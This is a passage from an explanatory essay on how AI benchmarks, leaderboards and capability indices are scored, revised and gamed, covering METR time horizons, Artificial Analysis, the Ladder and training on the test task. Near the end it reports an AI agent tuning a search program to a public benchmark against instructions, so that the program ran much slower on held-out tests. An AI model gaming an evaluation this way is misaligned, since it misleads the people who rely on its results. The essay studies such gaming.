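In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that reconciles some of this evidence. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups: those that had learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, and those that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers normally train one model of each size, so they may see a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on the seeds.

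The two groups were still distinct when the team used a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring had not created them. The team found a similar split when it partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news and MMLU questions. But many models in the weaker group scored near zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That jump is real, but it is weak evidence of when a model acquires the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test. Researchers also have not repeated the experiment by training very large models from scratch, which would be extremely expensive.

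Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions on any of 12 benchmarks across thousands of public models. This is consistent with Zhao's result, because averaging over so many different models would smooth out jumps in individual ones. But performance is still hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18.

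Recent reviews fall between the two camps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularities but don't eliminate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes many reported jumps partly to the choice of metric or the mix of tasks, and others to real transitions. A jump in an exact-match score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in a model, unless it also appears under a smoother metric.

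No company seems to have picked these metrics to make its models' progress look dramatic. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy were standard, and about 450 researchers contributed to BIG-Bench. The BIG-Bench paper reported that some jumps disappeared when answers could earn partial credit, before Schaeffer and colleagues made the argument systematically.

The same multiplication can also make progress look too slow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability *p*. If it never corrects a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing

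*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps without an error. At *p* = 0.99, that is about 69 steps, and at 0.999 it is about 693. On a benchmark of single steps, this tenfold improvement would look like a gain of less than one point near saturation. For someone who needs the whole task done, the steep curve is the informative one.

Errors in real models are not independent, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B made almost no mistakes on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models without a separate reasoning phase became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained earlier ones. The formula explains why small gains can matter so much, but a score on short tasks is a poor basis for calculating how long a task a model can finish.

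### Losing points for a wrong answer

On most benchmarks, a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing never lowers its score. Suppose a model knows half the answers to GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. It scores 50% if it declines to answer the rest and about 62.5% if it guesses at random.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. According to the paper, some errors arise early in training because a model can't always distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, and they persist because developers later tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

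In a blog post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had an accuracy of 24%, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half.

The researchers propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and tell models to answer only if they are more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect

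*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at *t* = 0.75 it costs 3.

| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 24 − 225 = −201 |

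A score of 100 means that every answer is correct. Even a small penalty puts the newer model ahead, as long as it is more than 0.04 points per error. It is harder to say how good either model is, because with both penalties the two models score below 0, which is what a program that always replied "I don't know" would score.

These calculations also apply the new rule to answers the models gave under instructions that didn't mention it. A model might guess less if the instructions announced a penalty. Developers also adapt to scoring rules, as Microsoft's speech team did when it deleted "uh" and "um" from its system's transcripts because under the official rules those words could only add errors. The table shows how the models behaved on an ordinary test, so it may exaggerate how badly o4-mini would do on one with a stated threshold.

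OpenAI's argument suited its newest products, since it turned a two-point loss in accuracy into a large win. But OpenAI compared only its own models and also published the accuracy scores. The practice it criticized was also widespread. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight major benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. These benchmarks come from different universities and companies, which suggests the practice is more a convention than a way to benefit any one developer.

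The convention of not penalizing wrong answers makes sense for some tasks. If a programmer can test a model's code, a failed attempt does little harm and a lucky one is useful. But a wrong statement about a drug dose may do far more harm than a correct one does good. The right penalty depends on the use, so any single penalty will suit some customers better than others.

Two months after the OpenAI paper, Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual questions from many fields that includes such a penalty. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, the same penalty as *t* = 0.5. The index runs from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero at launch.

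Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best accuracy, both with 39%. Of the remaining 61% of questions, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to 64% and GPT-5 to 81%, or about 39% and 49% of the whole test. Subtracting these from their accuracy gives index scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered fewer questions correctly than either but came first, with an index score of 4.8.

GPT-5 thus lost its share of first place under the rule OpenAI itself had recommended. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, so any penalty for errors would put Grok 4 ahead. For models with different accuracy, such as Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, the order can depend on the size of the penalty.

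Companies could also choose a flattering number from this test. *AA-Omniscience* reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B had low rates but answered fewer questions correctly than the leading models, and a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero. By the same measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 33% and o4-mini's 99%. An announcement would need to give both accuracy and the hallucination rate for readers to work out how often a model was right and how often it was wrong.

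Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will change much while accuracy dominates the best-known leaderboards. They want to change how existing benchmarks are scored. This would require no new questions, but new scores would not be comparable with old ones unless testers had kept each model's answers and could regrade them.

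## Leaderboards and indices that change their own contents

In 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable AI models, regraded 3,751 models with a better grading program. But organizations that track the whole field often replace the tests themselves, and regrading old answers can't make scores from different tests comparable. Between June and October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised every test in its Intelligence Index. The top score fell from 73 in late 2025 to 58 in October 2026, although models had become far more capable over that period.

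### Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started its leaderboard in 2023, after one of its teams found it almost impossible to reproduce the scores in other developers' papers. The company ran every model in the same setup, on spare capacity in its own computing cluster.

Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software used to run MMLU. Three programs were in common use: the original from UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM and one from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used.

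| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

All three used the same questions but scored the models' answers differently. The original program took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. HELM took the model's most probable output, whatever it was, so a model got no credit if some other word was more probable than any of the letters. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

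Falcon 40B scored four points higher than LLaMA 65B with EleutherAI's program but eight points lower with the original. EleutherAI's program also put the models' scores closer together. LLaMA 65B led Falcon 7B by only 14 points, compared with 38 in the original, so progress from weak to strong models would have looked much slower. EleutherAI's contributors changed the program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

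In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests in its Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had matched the human baseline on several of the old tests, and some developers had trained on data that included test material. The six new tests included GPQA, the hardest problems from a competition mathematics dataset, and MMLU-Pro, a revised MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four.

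Hugging Face also began to correct for guessing. If a question has *k* options, a model that guesses at random is right 1/*k* of the time. The correction subtracts this share and stretches the rest of the scale to run from 0 to 100%:

corrected score = (raw score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

When scores are normalized for guessing, a raw score of 40% becomes 15/75, or 20%, on questions with four options, and 30/90, or 33%, on questions with ten. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, any score below the guessing rate counts as zero.

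The correction also changes each test's weight in the average, because it widens gaps between models by a third on four-option tests but only by a ninth on ten-option ones. On GPQA, a four-option test, the chat version of Llama 3 70B had a raw score of about 29% and the version without chat training about 40%. The correction turned these into 4.9 and 19.7, widening the gap from 11 points to almost 15.

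Hugging Face gives a hypothetical example in which correcting for random guessing reverses the ranking of two models. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while Model B scores 10 and 40. Model A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Random guessing would earn 50 on the two-option test, so Model A's corrected score on it is 4 and Model B's is 0. This gives Model B the higher corrected average, 5 to 2.

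The correction for guessing was slightly wrong for MMLU-Pro because about 17% of its questions have fewer than ten options, as a user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*. Hugging Face agreed, but later closed the discussion for inactivity. Since those questions have between three and nine options, the true guessing rate is between 10.2% and 14%, and a raw score of 40% should become 30% to 33%.

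A grading error in the mathematics test did far more damage. Models had to end each solution with a set sentence containing the answer, and the grader often missed correct answers in any other format. It also failed to recognize 0.333333 as 1/3. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that a better grader raised the average mathematics score by 4.66 points. DeepSeek's scores almost tripled, Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled theirs, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same. Hugging Face had found the problem because its scores for Qwen were far below the ones Alibaba reported, which turned out to be more accurate.

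The leaderboard closed a month later. burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended other rankings, starting with Chatbot Arena. Hugging Face says more than 11,000 models have been evaluated since 2023.

Hugging Face kept the old results in a public archive and published the top 20 before and after the regrading. But it never linked the averages from 2023 and 2024. The best model started at 43 points on the new tests, so a reader who joined the two series would have seen a sharp fall. The regrading, by contrast, raised mathematics scores without any change in the models.

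### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs several tests on each model and publishes a weighted average of the scores. The version history in its methodology lists eight changes to the tests or weights between August 2025 and October 2026, and version 2.1 lasted one day.

The table shows the weights in three recent versions.

| Test | v4.1 (June 2026) | v4.3 (September) | v5 (October) |
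|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 20% | 10% | none |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | none | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | none | none |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | none | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | none | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 6% | 5% | none |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (v2.1) | 10% (v4.0) | 10% (v4.0) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | none |
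| FrontierCode 2.0 | none | none | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | none | none | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | none | none |
| CritPt (research physics) | 6% | 10% | 10% (harder subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% (revised) |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for errors) | 12% | 15% | 15% (revised) |

Many of these changes had good reasons. GPQA Diamond was saturated, and with a weight of 6%, it could separate the six leading models in OpenAI's September tables by only 0.2 index points. VentureBeat notes that companies' marketing had long cited the three tests that Artificial Analysis removed in January 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% to make gaming harder, and version 5 raised it to 60%.

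Changing an index's weights can reverse the ranking of two models even if the tests stay the same. Suppose an index consists of a coding test and a knowledge test. Model A scores 70 on coding and 40 on knowledge, while Model B scores 50 on coding and 65 on knowledge.

| Weight of coding | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 = 56 |
| 40% | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 65 = 59 |

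If coding has weight *w*, A's lead is 20*w* − 25(1 − *w*), which is positive only when *w* is more than about 56%. A therefore trails if coding makes up 50% of the index and leads if it makes up 60%, so an operator who has no view on which weight is right can't say which model is better.

A revision in June 2026 had this effect on real models. Artificial Analysis upgraded three tests, removed a saturated one and gave more weight to tasks that require a model to take actions. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) records the scores from June 7, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new ones on June 16.

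| Model | June 7 | June 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two points behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro to two points ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its rank among these six models, but its gap to the leader grew from 4 points to 10. Some models lost twice as many points as others, so subtracting a constant would not convert old scores to new ones. The June 7 copy does not give the models' reasoning settings, so different settings might explain part of a change.

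The January revision had also changed the order of the top models. Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 as tied for first on version 3.0 with 73 points each, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 70. On version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

A revision can also change how much a new model seems to improve on the last one. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index the next day, and on that version Astra led Sol by 4 points. The two new tests account for only about one of those points. Astra led by 5 points on GDP.pdf, which had a 10% weight and so added about 0.5 to the gap. It led by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase, which adds 0.6 under the formula Artificial Analysis uses today. Most of the gain must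 therefore have come from new weights for the older tests, the removal of GPQA Diamond and changes in grading.

There is little sign that Artificial Analysis meant to help OpenAI, though the timing was awkward. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, and Artificial Analysis had been planning the changes for months. It said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable while developers were releasing major models.

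With version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best score among models people could download was 32.

Most of Kimi's 12-point deficit comes from tests that were new or revised in version 5. Kimi trailed Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode. Each has a weight of 15%, so together they account for at least 6.5 points of the deficit. The revised Humanity's Last Exam adds about 3 points, and the new physics subset adds 1.6. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis kept, Kimi had the highest score of any model.

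Open-weight models more likely lost ground because the new tests are harder in ways that favor the leading proprietary models than because their developers had trained on the old tests' public questions. Kimi's deficit was largest on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which has private questions. The difference between the models may be real and important, but it didn't appear in October.

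Version 5 also makes extra reasoning look more valuable. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose by 10 points from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting on version 4.3, and by 20 points on version 5.

Artificial Analysis doesn't normally keep old and new scores side by side. In August, it changed the models that grade answers and switched all its published results to the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 5 does compare a few gaps with those in version 4.3.

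Raschka (2026), an AI researcher, stores both sets of scores himself in his online gallery of model designs. On November 2, only 15 of its 110 entries had a version 5 score. Readers who want to compare this year's models with older ones will often find that the older ones have no version 5 score.

Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this problem with a separate Progress Index, which it launched with version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale. It can then change the main index as often as necessary, provided readers stop using that index to measure long-term progress.

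Artificial Analysis is a private company with outside investors, and it works with some of the companies it ranks. In November 2026 it launched a test with Google DeepMind. FrontierCode, which makes up 15% of the index, comes from Cognition, which sells a programming agent. To limit any bias toward a company's own models, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to grade part of AA-Briefcase.

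Frequent revision is also hard work. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful tests of the best models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that relies on donations, reports a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure it reliably if it has enough long tasks.

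METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve can be written as

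P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. That implies a *β* of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, and would succeed about 12% of the time on tasks that take a person 20 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

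The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons greatly affects how capable a model sounds, but has little effect on the measured speed of progress, since both have grown at similar rates. Neither figure means that a model is equally reliable on all tasks of the same length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

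In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the old and new estimates together, in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
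| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' horizons fell and newer models' horizons rose, so progress looked faster. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks, and 59 times as long on the new ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grew by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6.

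The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring because METR used the same old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations instead of retesting them.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The uncertainty is also large, with overlapping ranges for GPT-5 of 68 to 281 minutes on the old tasks and 117 to 480 on the new ones. But these ranges show how much a result might vary with an entirely different set of tasks, whereas most of METR's tasks stayed the same. A change from 165 days to 131 is therefore large for a revision of this kind.

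METR changed its testing software at the same time, and measured the effect by running the old tasks in both programs. For o3, the new software alone lowered the horizon from 94 minutes to 78, but the new tasks raised it by more than that. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new software raised the horizon from 122 minutes to 164. Most of the differences between the programs could be due to chance, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. METR also tested three models on the new tasks in both programs, and each had almost the same horizon in both.

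Another correction, in March 2026, instead lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. METR (2026) had misapplied regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

Such details matter more as models get better, because fewer tasks remain that they fail. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have a measured human time, and METR estimated the others. Time horizons can also saturate. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

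METR's revisions are easier to check than Artificial Analysis's, because METR's website shows both versions of the time horizon and outsiders can download the data and code. But METR retested only 14 of the 33 models from the first version, partly because some were no longer available.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tries to avoid separate versions with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale. The index uses Ho and colleagues' formula for estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. When a benchmark becomes too easy, Epoch AI can add a harder one without discarding the old results. Models tested on different benchmarks remain comparable as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

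The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling all those values and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of an older language test, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index, so a ten-point lead there is not comparable to a ten-point lead on the Intelligence Index.

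The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which the researchers acknowledge is false. They made this assumption for simplicity, and the method predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well. When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the results show that the test is hard but not how hard, and the researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Later results can correct this, but they can also change the capability scores of older models that nobody has retested. Many of the benchmark scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

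To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched it with METR's original time horizons and arrived at

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

where *C* is the model's capability. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives 3.8 minutes for the first GPT-4, 108 for o3 and 181 for GPT-5. All three are proportionally closer to METR's revised estimates than to the original ones, even though the researchers fitted the formula to the originals. For Claude Opus 4, however, it gives 43 minutes, less than half of either METR estimate. METR's tasks are mostly software work, at which Claude models are strong, while Epoch AI's collection also includes image tests on which they do worse. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to METR's revision, and it shows how much a single number can hide.

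By the same formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year means that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. This is closer to METR's revised doubling time of 131 days than to its earlier figure of 165. The estimate of 0.55 changed little when the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, so the faster trend is probably not just a product of METR's new tasks.

Google DeepMind paid for the study behind the method, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the data.

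Revising an index can change the measured speed of progress even when the ranking of models hardly changes. Operators sometimes cite a stable ranking to defend a revision. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined thousands of benchmark scores into one measure of quality and estimated that the price of AI at a given level of quality falls by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. When he removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, an amount equal to two-thirds of the original estimate. Estimates of the speed of progress depend on the distances between models, and these changed even though the order hardly did.

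## Test designs that are harder to game

Replacing a benchmark's questions gives developers less time to adapt to them, but companies can also learn from the scores they receive after each test. In 2015 the organizers of the ImageNet contest found that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had tested its image-recognition software about four times as often as the rules allowed.

### Baidu and the two-a-week limit

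Participants uploaded their answers to ImageNet's server, which compared them with the correct ones and returned an error rate. Each participant was limited to two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), the Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in the 24 weeks to May 13, 2015. The limit allowed 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day period in March.

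The organizers described two ways a team can exploit the test. It can submit many nearly identical systems and report the one that scores highest by luck, or it can use the test results to decide which methods to develop further.

AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reports that Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The test had 100,000 images, so Baidu's lead over Google was about 220 images. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems with unrelated errors, the best of them would have looked about 180 images better than it really was. Its systems were probably variations on one design that made mostly the same errors, so luck would have helped less. Luck also can't explain most of Baidu's improvement from an earlier 5.98%, so the progress was probably largely real, although its first place is doubtful.

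ImageNet asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, after concluding that he had told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit. Wu denied cheating. He read the limit as applying to each person, which by his count allowed the paper's five authors about 260 submissions. He admitted that the team had exceeded even this limit in two weeks, and his reading does not explain why five authors needed 30 accounts.

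### The Ladder

Three months before the Baidu case became public, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed in *The Ladder* limiting what participants learn from each submission instead of how often they submit.

A participant with no skill can exploit an ordinary leaderboard. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50% on the leaderboard, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the combined answers would be about 61% correct on the test but only 50% correct on new questions.

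The Ladder makes this much harder. The organizer chooses a step size *η* and then, for each submission:

1. measures its error rate on the hidden answers;
2. checks whether this is lower than the team's published best by more than *η*;
3. if so, rounds the new error rate to a multiple of *η* and publishes it as the team's best;
4. if not, shows the team its old best again.

With a step size of one percentage point, five submissions might go as follows.

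| Submission | Measured error | Error shown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 12% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 11% |

The team can't tell that its second and third attempts were improvements, so it can't use such small differences to work out the hidden answers. The published figure can change at most about 100 times at this step size, no matter how many times the team submits.

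Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* submissions and *n* test questions, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the error an attacker can produce on an ordinary leaderboard by 10, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

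No leaderboard can remove the error completely. Even if a team prepares all its submissions before seeing any scores, the error can still be proportional to √(log *k* / *n*), because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. Companies that test many private variants on Arena benefit from the same effect.

A good step size is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two. On a test of ImageNet's size, if exactly one of the two systems was wrong on 2% of the images, the new one would need to get about 45 more images right than the previous best.

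Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's ranking was close to Kaggle's, and the differences near the top were not statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder barely distorts a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the proofs and a simulated attack. Blum and Hardt had not tried it in a live contest.

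The Ladder's main drawback is that honest teams don't learn about their small improvements. It also works poorly against someone who uses many accounts, as Baidu did. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team. This stricter version would work even if participants had several accounts.

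The Ladder also requires someone other than the developer to hold the answers. AI companies today can run their models on any public benchmark as often as they like, and no leaderboard rule limits what they learn from the results.

### Secret and renewed questions

A held-out test can expose tuning that has already happened, as well as prevent contamination. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes having an AI agent spend a month writing a text-search program. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one on a large public benchmark, but 10 times slower on a second benchmark that the agent had not been working on, where some searches took too long to finish. Luu had told the agent not to overfit. Its work generalized somewhat better after he said he would also judge it on a held-out test.

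Benchmark gaming used to require skilled engineers. Luu recalls that Sun, a computer maker, once found a way to make one program in a standard processor benchmark run twelve times as fast. An AI agent can now search for such tricks easily, which makes held-out tests more valuable.

Keeping test questions secret has drawbacks. Errors can go uncorrected when outsiders cannot check the questions, as happened with FrontierMath. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that private tests give their owners sole control over access, updates and scoring.

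Some operators regularly add new questions instead of keeping the same ones secret forever. LiveBench, a general test for language models, has replaced questions monthly and published them after use so that outsiders can check them. LiveCodeBench groups programming problems by date, so testers can limit a model's test to problems newer than its training data. Both methods require a steady supply of new questions, and Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to keep writing them. A model's score can also change because one month's questions are harder than the previous month's.

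The way new questions are selected can introduce another bias. Wohnig and colleagues object that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. As an extreme case, suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, and which questions one can answer is unrelated to which the other can. If the test keeps only questions the first model fails, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally good. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is smaller. But selecting questions that older models fail can still make newer models appear to have improved more than they have.

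Keeping test questions secret or replacing them does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice exams will do better on a new one even if every question is original.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that nobody can effectively forbid training on the test task, and that it is often sensible. They propose that evaluators give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

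They tested 56 base models, which had not yet been tuned for chat, on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports from around then began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training run. They then fitted the formula

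accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, *c* is the point at which performance starts to rise above guessing, *α* is the rate at which it rises, and *r* is the score from random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power.

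The team next trained every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This data was not meant to teach the models the test questions themselves.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the practice | 7 points | 19 points |
| Newer models' lead after the practice | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
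| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in a model's rank | 16 places | 21 places |

The older models gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had it. The researchers also measured how much the best accuracy at each level of computing power had improved since November 2023. After equal practice, the improvement was about a sixth as large as it was without the practice.

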